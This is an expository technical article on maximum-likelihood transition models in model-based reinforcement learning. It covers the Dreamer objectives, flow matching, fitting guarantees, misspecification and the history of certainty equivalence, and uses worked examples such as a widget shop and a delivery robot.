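# Maximum-likelihood transition models in model-based reinforcement learning and the limits of their robustness

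## Transition models, planning and the data they are learned from

In model-based reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods, a program learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, then uses the predictions to decide what to do. Researchers have used it to control robots and to play board games and video games. The predictor is usually a single model fitted by maximum likelihood, which means the designers keep whichever candidate model gives the recorded observations the highest probability. The program then plans as if that model were the true one. This works well in some settings and badly in others, depending in large part on where the data came from.

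### The decision problem

Most work in the field starts from the Markov decision process, which operations researchers developed in the 1950s. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not help predict the next state.

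*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes a student exercise about a shop that sells widgets. The state is the number of widgets in stock, from zero to five. Each day the owner orders zero, two or four more. Customers then want zero, one, two, three or four widgets, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each sale brings in 1.2, rent is 1 a day, storage costs 0.05 per widget already in stock, and an order of $u$ widgets costs $\sqrt{u}$. If the shop has two widgets and the owner orders two, the day ends with four in stock with probability 0.1, three with 0.3, two with 0.3, one with 0.2 and none with 0.1. The transition model consists of eighteen such probability distributions, one for each combination of stock level and order.

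Larger problems have too many state-action pairs for a table, so the model is usually a neural network instead. When the network is large and predicts images or compressed ("latent") states, researchers tend to call it a world model. A robot with a camera does not observe its full state and has to infer it from what it has seen so far.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

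$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the discount factor $\gamma$ by assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The average length of the interaction is then about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, called the effective horizon. A robot that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ has an effective horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

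The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Value and immediate reward can rank actions differently. In the shop example, an owner with an empty shelf expects to lose 0.61 that day by ordering two widgets and 0.72 by ordering four. But if the owner always orders the same number and only when the shelf is empty, then at $\gamma = 0.95$ the empty shop has a value of about −7.3 with orders of two and about +0.7 with orders of four, because bulk orders are cheaper per widget and the stock lasts for more days of trading.

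Calculations like this one rest on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The transition model supplies the weights in the inner sum. An error in one state's transition probabilities therefore distorts the value of that state, which in turn distorts the value of every state from which the policy can reach it.

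One more definition matters for everything that follows. A policy running in an environment visits some state-action pairs often and others never, and its visitation distribution records how often:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi, P).$$

(Some authors average over time steps without discounting.) The expected return is the average reward under this distribution, multiplied by the effective horizon. Starting from an empty shelf, an owner who orders four widgets when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise visits five of the eighteen state-action pairs. The stock never reaches five, and data collected this way contain no orders of four with three widgets still on the shelf. A dataset's coverage is how well it represents the pairs that some policy of interest would visit.

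### Learning with and without a model

An owner who knew the demand probabilities could compute the best policy directly. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition model and has to work from experience.

Model-free methods learn behaviour from experience without predicting what comes next. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate of the return from each action in each state and adjusts it after every observed transition. Such methods can need a great deal of data, which is a serious problem when each data point takes a real robot's time. What the agent learns is also tied to one task. If the wholesale price changed, the stored estimates would describe the wrong problem, whereas an owner with a model of demand could plug in the new price and plan again from the same records. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*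 that a learned value function is specific to a particular policy, while a learned transition model can be used to evaluate others.

In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) say that a model provides "reversible access" to the environment's dynamics. A planner can try an action in the model, go back to the same state and try another, which it can't do in the real shop.

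The simplest model-based method has two steps. The designer first runs some policy, records the transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ and fits a model $\hat P$ to them, then plans or trains a policy inside $\hat P$. The first step is ordinary supervised learning that predicts the next state from the state and action, and control engineers call it system identification. The reward function often needs fitting too, but the transitions tend to be harder, because the reward adds only one number to the prediction and in many applications the designer wrote the reward function. Gammelli and colleagues say this method works for relatively well-behaved systems, provided that the data cover the state-action space and the model is accurate enough to plan with.

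There are two main ways to carry out the second step.

- In decision-time planning, the agent searches over actions whenever it has to act. A common version in robotics is model-predictive control. From the current state, the agent simulates many candidate action sequences in the model, picks the one with the highest predicted return, executes only its first action, observes where it really ended up, and searches again.
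- In background planning, the search happens earlier. The agent generates rollouts, which are sequences of states produced by running a policy inside the learned model, and trains the policy on them as if they were real experience. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in the early 1990s, is the classic case: after each real step the agent performs several extra updates on transitions drawn from the model.

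*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) compares background planning, which does its computation during training and produces a policy that reacts at once, with decision-time planning, which is slower in use but adapts immediately when the goal changes. The two are easy to combine. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, uses a learned policy to propose moves and a search through a learned model to refine them. The methods differ in robustness because a trained policy carries the model's errors into deployment, whereas a search is exposed to those errors at every step but also starts each time from a new observation of the real state.

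Some current systems depart from the two-step recipe. MuZero trains its model to predict values accurately, not to reproduce the next observation. DreamZero, a recent robot system built on a pretrained video generator, produces future video frames and the robot's actions together, so it has no separate model for a planner to query. The same roadmap credits such designs with broad physical knowledge absorbed from video and with learning new tasks from few or no examples. It also notes that fusing the model and the policy makes it harder to tell an error in one from an error in the other, or to measure how uncertain the dynamics are. The two-step recipe keeps these questions separate, so it is the natural setting for studying them.

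### Where the data come from

In online learning the two steps form a loop. The agent acts, adds the new transitions to its records, refits the model, improves its policy and acts again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this loop as the core of the model-based approach. The loop corrects certain errors by itself. If the fitted model is too optimistic about an action, the planner will favour that action, the agent will try it, and the disappointing result will enter the data. But if the model wrongly predicts that an action is bad, the planner avoids it, and the agent collects no new data to correct the model unless it explores on purpose.

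In offline learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset, collected by some earlier and possibly unknown "behaviour policy", and must produce a new policy without interacting with the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The data are treatment histories, the actions are those physicians chose, and researchers cannot try a half-trained policy on patients.

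The aim of planning is to find a policy that does better than the recorded behaviour, which means acting differently. The learner therefore needs predictions for state-action pairs that are rare in the data or missing from it. Machine learning's usual guarantees assume that a model will face the same distribution of inputs that it was trained on, but the new policy changes that distribution.

Levine and colleagues illustrate the disadvantage of a fixed dataset with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues about imitation. A learner trains on examples of the correct action, then performs a task of $H$ steps, erring at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the training data. If the dataset is fixed, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can also collect correct answers for the states that its own policy visits, the bound grows as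 $H\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively, ignoring constant factors. They differ because a single mistake can lead the learner into unfamiliar states, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and the learner may stay in such states until the task ends. Imitation is an easier case than planning in a learned model, since the learner is given the correct action for every state in its data.

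### Two kinds of uncertainty

A coin known to be fair lands heads with probability one half, and watching more tosses does not improve the forecast for the next one. This uncertainty belongs to the process itself, and statisticians call it aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice.

An unfamiliar coin adds a second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, about which description of the coin is true. If it lands heads in seven tosses out of ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7. That estimate could easily be well off, since a fair coin produces seven or more heads in ten tosses about one time in six. More data reduce this uncertainty. The typical error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tosses, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The error is about 0.14 after ten tosses and about 0.014 after a thousand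 tosses with 700 heads. By then a fair coin is no longer a plausible explanation, but the next toss is still uncertain, with a chance of heads close to 70%.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the model takes into account. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who could measure exactly how the coin left the thumb could predict the landing better than chance, so part of what had looked like pure randomness was really missing knowledge. Likewise, if the shop's demand depends on the weather but the ledger doesn't record it, the effect of rain will look like chance. The distinction is still useful in practice once the designer has decided what the state includes.

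Transition models can represent aleatoric uncertainty because they output a probability distribution over next states. This distribution does not represent epistemic uncertainty. A predicted 0.7 probability of heads is the same whether it was estimated from ten tosses or a thousand. The problem can occur even in a deterministic environment. Moerland and colleagues show a model fitted to three observations of a noiseless curve, and its predictions are clearly wrong where there are no observations.

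Suppose the owner, who normally orders four widgets only when the shelf is empty, has twice ordered four with three still in stock. After three years, the ledger holds over 400 records of the first situation and two of the second. The fitted model turns each into a row of probabilities that add up to one. Planning as if this model were true, which is called certainty equivalence, treats both rows as equally reliable. The alternative is to keep many models that fit the records about equally well and use their disagreement to identify situations with few records. This takes more computation and requires a way to act when the models disagree. The usual method avoids these difficulties by keeping one fitted model, but it discards the information about how well the data support it. When does losing that information lead to worse decisions?

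## How maximum likelihood fits a transition model

Let $P_\theta$ be a family of candidate transition models, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers: the entries of a table or the weights of a network. Given $n$ recorded transitions, maximum likelihood picks

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Taking the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and the same $\theta$ maximises both. The likelihood of the full dataset also depends on how likely the behaviour policy was to choose each action, but those probabilities do not involve $\theta$, so they do not affect the fit. The model can therefore be fitted without knowing which policy collected the data.

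In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe fitting a transition model by maximum likelihood and then planning in it as perhaps the most standard form of model-based reinforcement learning. The form of the objective depends on what a "next state" is, and some losses used in practice are related to maximum likelihood but not equivalent to it.

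### Counting outcomes

A delivery robot at a junction can take a long route, a short route or a third route that it has never tried. Each trip ends with the robot either at its destination or stuck. If a route has $n$ trips and $k$ arrivals, an arrival probability of $p$ gives the record a log-likelihood of

$$k \log p + (n-k)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = k/n$, the observed frequency.

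| Route | Trips | Arrivals | Estimated chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For the third route, the log-likelihood is zero for every value of $p$, so every value maximizes it. Software still has to fill the empty cell, using a default that doesn't come from the data. The tabular formula in the survey by Luo and colleagues spreads the probability evenly over all states, which would mean 0.5 here. The survey also describes R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that assumes a rarely tried action leaves the agent where it is and gives the largest possible reward.

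The estimate discards how steeply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak. For the long route, lowering the arrival chance from 0.80 to 0.60 makes the record about 9,400 times less probable. For the short route, lowering it from 1.00 to 0.80 only halves the probability of the record.

### Continuous states and tokens

A robot's position is not one of a short list of outcomes, so the model has to output a probability density. The usual choice is a Gaussian, with a network that predicts both its mean $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ and its variance $\sigma^2_\theta(s,a)$. For a state with one coordinate, the negative log-likelihood of a transition is

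$$\frac{(s' - \mu_\theta(s,a))^2}{2\,\sigma^2_\theta(s,a)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2_\theta(s,a) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term measures the prediction error relative to the predicted spread. The second grows with the spread, which penalizes the network for shrinking the first term by predicting a very large variance everywhere. The same formula applies to states with multiple coordinates, with a covariance matrix replacing $\sigma^2$.

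If the designer fixes the variance, the second term is constant and only the squared error is left. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) lists squared error as the customary choice for deterministic models and Gaussian maximum likelihood for stochastic ones. Squared error is itself maximum likelihood under the assumption that every coordinate has the same amount of Gaussian noise in every state. Recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared errors by 10,000, which amounts to assuming that this coordinate is far less noisy than the others.

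The assumption is sometimes right. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the example of linear control problems with known Gaussian noise, where squared error and maximum likelihood coincide. The assumption is usually wrong for camera images. Jiang points out that a small squared error between pixels does not make the predicted distribution close to the true one in total variation. Two deterministic predictions that differ even slightly are at total variation distance 1, the maximum. Jiang also cites a 2017 finding by Talvitie that models trained on raw pixels easily generate configurations that the real system can never produce.

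Why not use the exact likelihood for images, then? Jiang's explanation is that it turns prediction into classification with every possible image as a separate label. Token-based world models make this manageable by first turning each observation into a string of discrete symbols. One recent example is Simulus, an agent that *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) tests on video games, simulated robots and symbolic grid maps. If a frame becomes 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, there are about $10^{43}$ possible frames, but the chain rule of probability splits the prediction into 16 choices among 512 options:

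$$-\log P_\theta(s' \mid s,a) = -\sum_{j=1}^{16} \log P_\theta(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}, s, a).$$

Each term is the cross-entropy loss that language models use, which is minus the log of the probability given to the token that came next. For a table with one free probability per outcome, minimising this loss gives the observed frequencies. The likelihood is of the tokens, so it excludes any detail that the tokenizer discards.

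### Latent states and the Dreamer objective

A different way to handle images is to predict a compressed state $z_t$ that nobody observes. PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built to control simulated robots from images, started the line of work that led to the Dreamer agents. Its transition model predicts $z_t$ from $z_{t-1}$ and the last action, and a decoder predicts the image $o_t$ from $z_t$. The probability of the recorded images is then an integral over every possible sequence of latent states:

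$$\log p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \log \int \prod_t p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, p(o_t \mid z_t)\, dz_{1:T}.$$

With neural networks inside it, nobody can compute this integral directly. PlaNet adds an encoder $q$, a network that guesses the latent state from the images and actions so far. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral turns it into an average over the encoder's guesses. The log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), which gives the evidence lower bound:

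$$\log p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(o_t \mid z_t)] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\big] \Big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$, is the average extra log loss from predicting with $p$ instead of $q$ when outcomes follow $q$. The first term of the bound is larger when the decoder can rebuild the image from the latent state. The second term compares the encoder's estimate of the latent state, made after the image arrives, with the transition model's prediction, made before it arrives.

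The transition model appears only in the KL term. If the encoder were fixed, minimising that term would be ordinary maximum likelihood, with the encoder's latent states as the recorded outcomes. But the encoder trains at the same time, so its training partly determines what the transition model has to predict. Jiang warns that a loss based on latent prediction alone favours degenerate encoders that make the next latent state trivial to predict. Reconstruction prevents this, because the decoder cannot rebuild the image if the encoder discards it. *MuDreamer* (2024) and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) train Dreamer-style models without reconstructing pixels, and their objectives no longer bound the likelihood of the observations.

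DreamerV3, the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran on more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, keeps the structure of the bound but changes its weights. It uses the KL term twice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]).$$

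The operator sg ("stop gradient") treats its argument as a constant, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prediction toward the encoder and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves the encoder toward the prediction. With equal weights and no clipping, their sum would have the same gradient as the KL term in the bound. DreamerV3 weights them 1 and 0.1, which leaves the encoder freer to keep details that are hard to predict. Clipping switches off each loss once the divergence falls below 1 nat (the unit of information for natural logarithms). DreamerV3 also compresses large values in vector inputs and rewards before computing the prediction loss.

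The result is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood, but it works better. In an ablation on 14 tasks, the KL weighting and clipping contributed more than any other robustness technique. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) still uses these clipped losses. Pure frequency estimates can also give possible events zero probability. The short route's estimate of 1.00 does this for failure, so the first failure would make the loss infinite. DreamerV3 prevents this by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into its latent predictions, which keeps every probability above zero.

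### Dreamer 4 and flow matching

Dreamer 4 moves further from likelihood. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train a tokenizer that compresses video frames into continuous codes, using squared error plus a measure of perceptual similarity, and then freeze it. The dynamics model learns to predict the codes by removing noise. Let $z^1$ be the recorded code and $z^0$ a sample of Gaussian noise. Training mixes them at a random signal level $\tau$ between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (clean):

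$$z^\tau = (1-\tau) z^0 + \tau z^1.$$

The model uses flow matching. Its network takes $z^\tau$, the history and the actions, and outputs a prediction $\hat z^1$ of the clean code $z^1$. In the basic case the loss is $w(\tau)\,\|\hat z^1 - z^1\|^2$ with $w(\tau) = 0.9\tau + 0.1$. To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and moves in steps toward the network's current prediction.

The squared error here does not mean that the model assumes a Gaussian next state. Its relation to likelihood comes from treating the increasingly clean copies $z^\tau$ as a chain of latent variables and applying the same lower bound as PlaNet. Each link in the chain compares two Gaussians of equal variance, so its KL divergence is a multiple of $\|\hat z^1 - z^1\|^2$. The multiple is half the rise in the signal-to-noise ratio, $\tau^2/(1-\tau)^2$, across that link. As the links become very short,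 the bound on the negative log-likelihood becomes

$$\int_0^{\tau_{\max}} \frac{\tau}{(1-\tau)^3}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z^1 - z^1\|^2 \, d\tau \;+\; \text{terms for the two ends of the chain},$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is a level just short of clean. The likelihood bound and Dreamer 4's basic loss therefore average the same squared errors with different weights. Between $\tau = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.9$ the likelihood weight rises from 4 to 900, while Dreamer 4's rises from 0.55 to 0.91. Likelihood puts far more emphasis on the last traces of noise, where the finest details of the code are at stake.

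With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the weights on the noise levels would make no difference, as long as they were positive. The best guess at each level would still be the average of the clean codes consistent with the input, and a sampler that takes very small steps with these guesses would reproduce the true distribution. A real network has limited capacity, so the weights determine which errors it makes.

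Other parts of Dreamer 4's objective have no such link to likelihood. For larger sampling steps, the training target is the average of two half-sized steps taken by the network itself, rather than a recorded frame. This lets Dreamer 4 produce a frame in four passes. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026), which trains a 350-million-parameter world model on largely the same recipe, describes the loss as a regression term plus a "self-consistency bootstrap". Dreamer 4 also adds noise to the past frames during training, whereas the likelihood of a sequence conditions each frame on its true past. The tokenizer's perceptual loss does not assign probabilities to pixels. Theorems about maximum likelihood therefore do not apply directly to Dreamer 4.

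### What the fit guarantees

The main theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, a condition known as realizability. Suppose there are $|\mathcal{P}|$ candidates, and the $n$ recorded state-action pairs come from a distribution $\rho$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted model $\hat P$ and the true model $P^\star$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P^\star(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n},$$

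where TV is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. *FLAMBE* (2020), which analyses an exploration algorithm, uses a version that also allows the data-collecting policies to depend on earlier data, as they do in online learning.

In the proof, a candidate's error is its squared Hellinger distance from the true model, $H^2 = \sum_{s'} (\sqrt{P(s')} - \sqrt{P^\star(s')})^2$, averaged over $\rho$. The chance that a given wrong model achieves a higher likelihood than the true one on $n$ independent observations is at most $(1 - H^2/2)^n$, which is below $e^{-nH^2/2}$. The chance that this happens for any candidate with $H^2$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ is therefore at most $|\mathcal{P}|\,e^{-n\epsilon/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives $\epsilon = 2\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)/n$. The same threshold bounds squared total variation,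 which never exceeds $H^2$.

For a million candidates, 10,000 transitions and $\delta = 0.01$, the root-mean-square distance is at most 0.06. With a million times as many candidates, the bound rises only to 0.08, because it depends on the logarithm of the class size. For infinite classes, Wang and colleagues replace $|\mathcal{P}|$ with a bracketing number, the number of narrow bands of functions needed to cover the class. For a tabular model, the logarithm of that number grows roughly as the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

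The bound is uninformative for large networks. Hansen and Wang's dynamics model has 250 million parameters and was trained on about 20 million frames. Even if each parameter could take only 256 values, the right-hand side of the bound would be about 139, and squared total variation is never above 1. The theorem shows why maximum likelihood is a sound principle, but researchers have to test a world model of that size on held-out data to learn how accurate it is.

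Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, connects total variation to the loss that the program really minimises. The expected log loss of a model equals the entropy of the true outcomes, which no model can remove, plus the KL divergence from the true model to the fitted one. If that divergence averages 0.02 nats, the root-mean-square total variation distance is at most 0.1. At DreamerV3's clipping threshold of 1 nat, the inequality only limits the distance between the encoder's and the transition model's distributions to 0.71. (Part of that gap is unavoidable in a random environment, since only the encoder has access to the new image.)

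Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound when the fitted model assigns zero probability to a possible outcome. Suppose the short route's true chance of arrival is 0.80. The estimate of 1.00 is then off by 0.20 in total variation, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives failure zero probability. This is why the proof above uses the Hellinger distance.

The guarantee also covers only the average error over the recorded data. If the long route's true chance is 0.78 and the short route's is 0.80, the root-mean-square error over the 103 trips is just under 0.04, even though the short route's estimate is off by 0.20 and the third route has no weight in the average. To say anything about a new policy, Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, therefore also have to assume that the data cover the state-action pairs that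 some good policy visits.

### When no candidate is right

Realizability rarely holds exactly. Without it, more data still bring the fit closer to something. Since the entropy part of the expected loss does not depend on $\theta$, the fit tends toward the candidate with the smallest average KL divergence from the truth:

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\star(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

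Statisticians call this candidate the KL projection of the truth onto the class. It can assign high probability to outcomes that never occur. Suppose a robot drives toward a pillar and swerves left or right with equal probability, ending up about a metre to one side of the pillar's centre. The designer fits a single Gaussian to the robot's sideways position. The best fit matches the mean and variance of the data, so it is centred on the pillar with a standard deviation of about 1 metre, however much data the designer collects. Its most probable next position is inside the pillar, where the robot never goes, and 38% of its predicted positions lie within half a metre of the pillar's centre.

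The Gaussian spreads to cover both sides because of the direction of the divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes. This divergence heavily penalizes a model for giving very little probability to something that happens. Giving probability to things that never happen is penalized only because it leaves less for the real outcomes. A deterministic model fitted by squared error also predicts the pillar's position, but its prediction has no spread to suggest that something is wrong.

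A more flexible class solves the problem. A categorical distribution can put half its probability on each side, and *MuDreamer* reports that the second version of Dreamer replaced Gaussian latent states with categorical ones to improve performance. Flow matching also copes, despite its squared error, because the network receives a noisy copy of the answer. In the pillar example with outcomes at exactly −1 and +1, its best guess is

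$$\hat z^1 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau z^\tau}{(1-\tau)^2}\right).$$

At $\tau = 0$ this is 0, where the pillar is. At $\tau = 0.5$ with $z^\tau = 0.5$ it is 0.76, and at $\tau = 0.8$ with $z^\tau = 0.8$ it is almost 1. The sampler first moves toward the average and then toward one side.

The projection also depends on the prediction task. The PlaNet paper notes that a model with limited capacity, trained only on one-step predictions, is generally not the best at predicting several steps ahead. It proposes an objective called latent overshooting, which trains the model on predictions different numbers of steps ahead, although the final version of PlaNet did not need it. Other researchers have designed losses around value predictions instead.

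### What a predicted variance measures

A Gaussian model outputs a variance with every prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) treats this variance as aleatoric uncertainty rather than as a measure of the model's confidence, and uses disagreement among separately trained models to represent epistemic uncertainty. Wu and colleagues, however, suggest that a stochastic model can also express noise that comes from having too little data.

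The likelihood supports Berger and colleagues. Holding the mean fixed and setting the derivative of the Gaussian loss with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \text{average of } (s' - \mu(s,a))^2 \text{ over the recorded outcomes of } (s,a).$$

The fitted variance measures the scatter of outcomes around the predicted mean. With more data, it converges to the variance of the environment's noise, plus the squared error of the mean if the model class cannot represent the true mean. Unlike uncertainty about the parameters, it does not shrink to zero.

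The predicted variance tends to be too small when there is little data, which is also when the parameters are most uncertain. If a flexible model fits both the mean and the variance to $n$ outcomes of the same state-action pair, the fitted variance is on average $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance. This factor is two thirds for three outcomes and zero for a single outcome, which the fitted mean matches exactly.

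The routes have the same problem. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which the fitted model estimates as 0.16 for the long route and 0 for the short one. The short route therefore looks perfectly predictable and the long one risky, although the model has data from only three trips on the short route and a hundred on the long one. A route that succeeds only 37% of the time would produce three arrivals in three trips about 5% of the time.

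## Why planners usually rely on one estimate

A planner that treats the delivery robot's fitted table as correct will choose the short route based on three trips. This approach, called certainty equivalence, still has a good record. In some problems it gives the optimal decision, and in others no method can guarantee much better results from the same data.

### From paint factories to reinforcement learning

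The idea comes from the economics and control engineering of the 1950s. Suppose a factory has $x$ litres of paint in stock, makes $u$ more, faces random demand $D$, and wants to end the month with $T$ litres. If its loss is the square of the amount by which it misses the target, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+u-D-T)^2\big] = (x+u-\bar D-T)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(D),$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean demand. The choice of $u$ has no effect on the variance, so the manager can plan as if demand were certain to equal its mean.

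Herbert Simon proved a version of this result in 1956 for plans covering many periods, and Theil developed it further in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credits Simon with the original theorem and mentions a paint factory among its applications. The theorem requires a quadratic objective and linear relations between actions and results. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent describe the resulting two-step procedure, in which the planner optimises under perfect foresight and then substitutes the best forecasts for the unknown future values. They find that a similar split still works when the decision maker wants protection against a misspecified model, and that only the forecasting step changes.

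Simon's theorem covers random events in a system whose workings are known. In reinforcement learning, "certainty equivalence" means ignoring uncertainty about the workings themselves, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose the factory runs a machine for $u$ hours to make 10 litres, and its output per hour has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the manager's beliefs. The expected loss is $(u-10)^2 + \sigma^2u^2$. The variance term now depends on $u$, and the best choice is $10/(1+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 8 hours, with an expected loss of 20, while the certainty-equivalent choice of 10 hours has an expected loss of 25. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the best choice is 9.9 hours, and the two losses differ by only 1%. Malinvaud's *First Order Certainty Equivalence* (1969) showed that an approximate version of the theorem holds more generally when the functions involved are differentiable.

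Control engineers found a parallel result for linear systems with Gaussian noise and imperfect sensors. The best controller estimates the state from the sensor readings, then acts as if the estimate were exact. In the 1970s Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that this approach, called certainty equivalence, is optimal in linear-quadratic problems if and only if the actions do not affect how accurately the controller can estimate the state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts that Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample to the "only if" half.

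When the unknown is a parameter of the system, actions usually affect what the agent learns as well as how the system behaves. Control theorists call this the dual effect. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a minimal case in which the agent chooses $u$ and observes $y = \theta u + \text{noise}$. Suppose the best action is $u = \theta$ and the loss is $(u-\theta)^2$. If the agent estimates that $\theta$ is 0 and follows certainty equivalence, it chooses $u = 0$. The observation is then pure noise, so the estimate stays at 0 and the agent makes the same choice forever. If $\theta$ is actually 3, its loss is 9 at every step. The paper also identifies cases where certainty equivalence remains optimal for a single planning step despite the dual effect, because the expected future loss is the same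 whatever the agent does now.

By the 1990s certainty equivalence was a standard starting point in reinforcement learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the most conceptually straightforward way to use a learned model but raises serious objections. The method separates learning from acting at an arbitrary point, so an agent that has stopped learning will not detect changes in the environment. It also does not specify how to collect the data. Random exploration can be dangerous and very slow. In one environment it takes on the order of $2^n$ steps to reach the goal even once, compared with $n^2$ for an agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal. For $n = 20$ that is about a million steps against 400, ignoring constants.

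Refitting the model and replanning after every step removes the arbitrary separation between learning the model and acting on it. "Reinforcement Learning: A Survey" describes this approach as using data very effectively, but objects that it takes a great deal of computation even on fairly small problems and still ignores exploration. The survey favors methods that need less computation, such as Dyna. On a grid with 3,277 states, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps of experience to find the best policy, Dyna needed 62,000, and prioritized sweeping, which first updates the states most affected by new information, needed 28,000. Dyna and prioritized sweeping kept a single fitted model, but they treated every unvisited state as a goal. Faster computers have since weakened the objection about computation, but not the one about exploration.

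### One fit and one planning problem

A designer can fit a single model with standard supervised learning and then plan in it with a standard planning algorithm. Both steps have mature software, and either can be replaced without changing the other. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe this combination as standard engineering practice and note that feedback can often compensate for modelling errors. For example, a controller that observes a robot's real position at every step can correct drift that its model did not predict.

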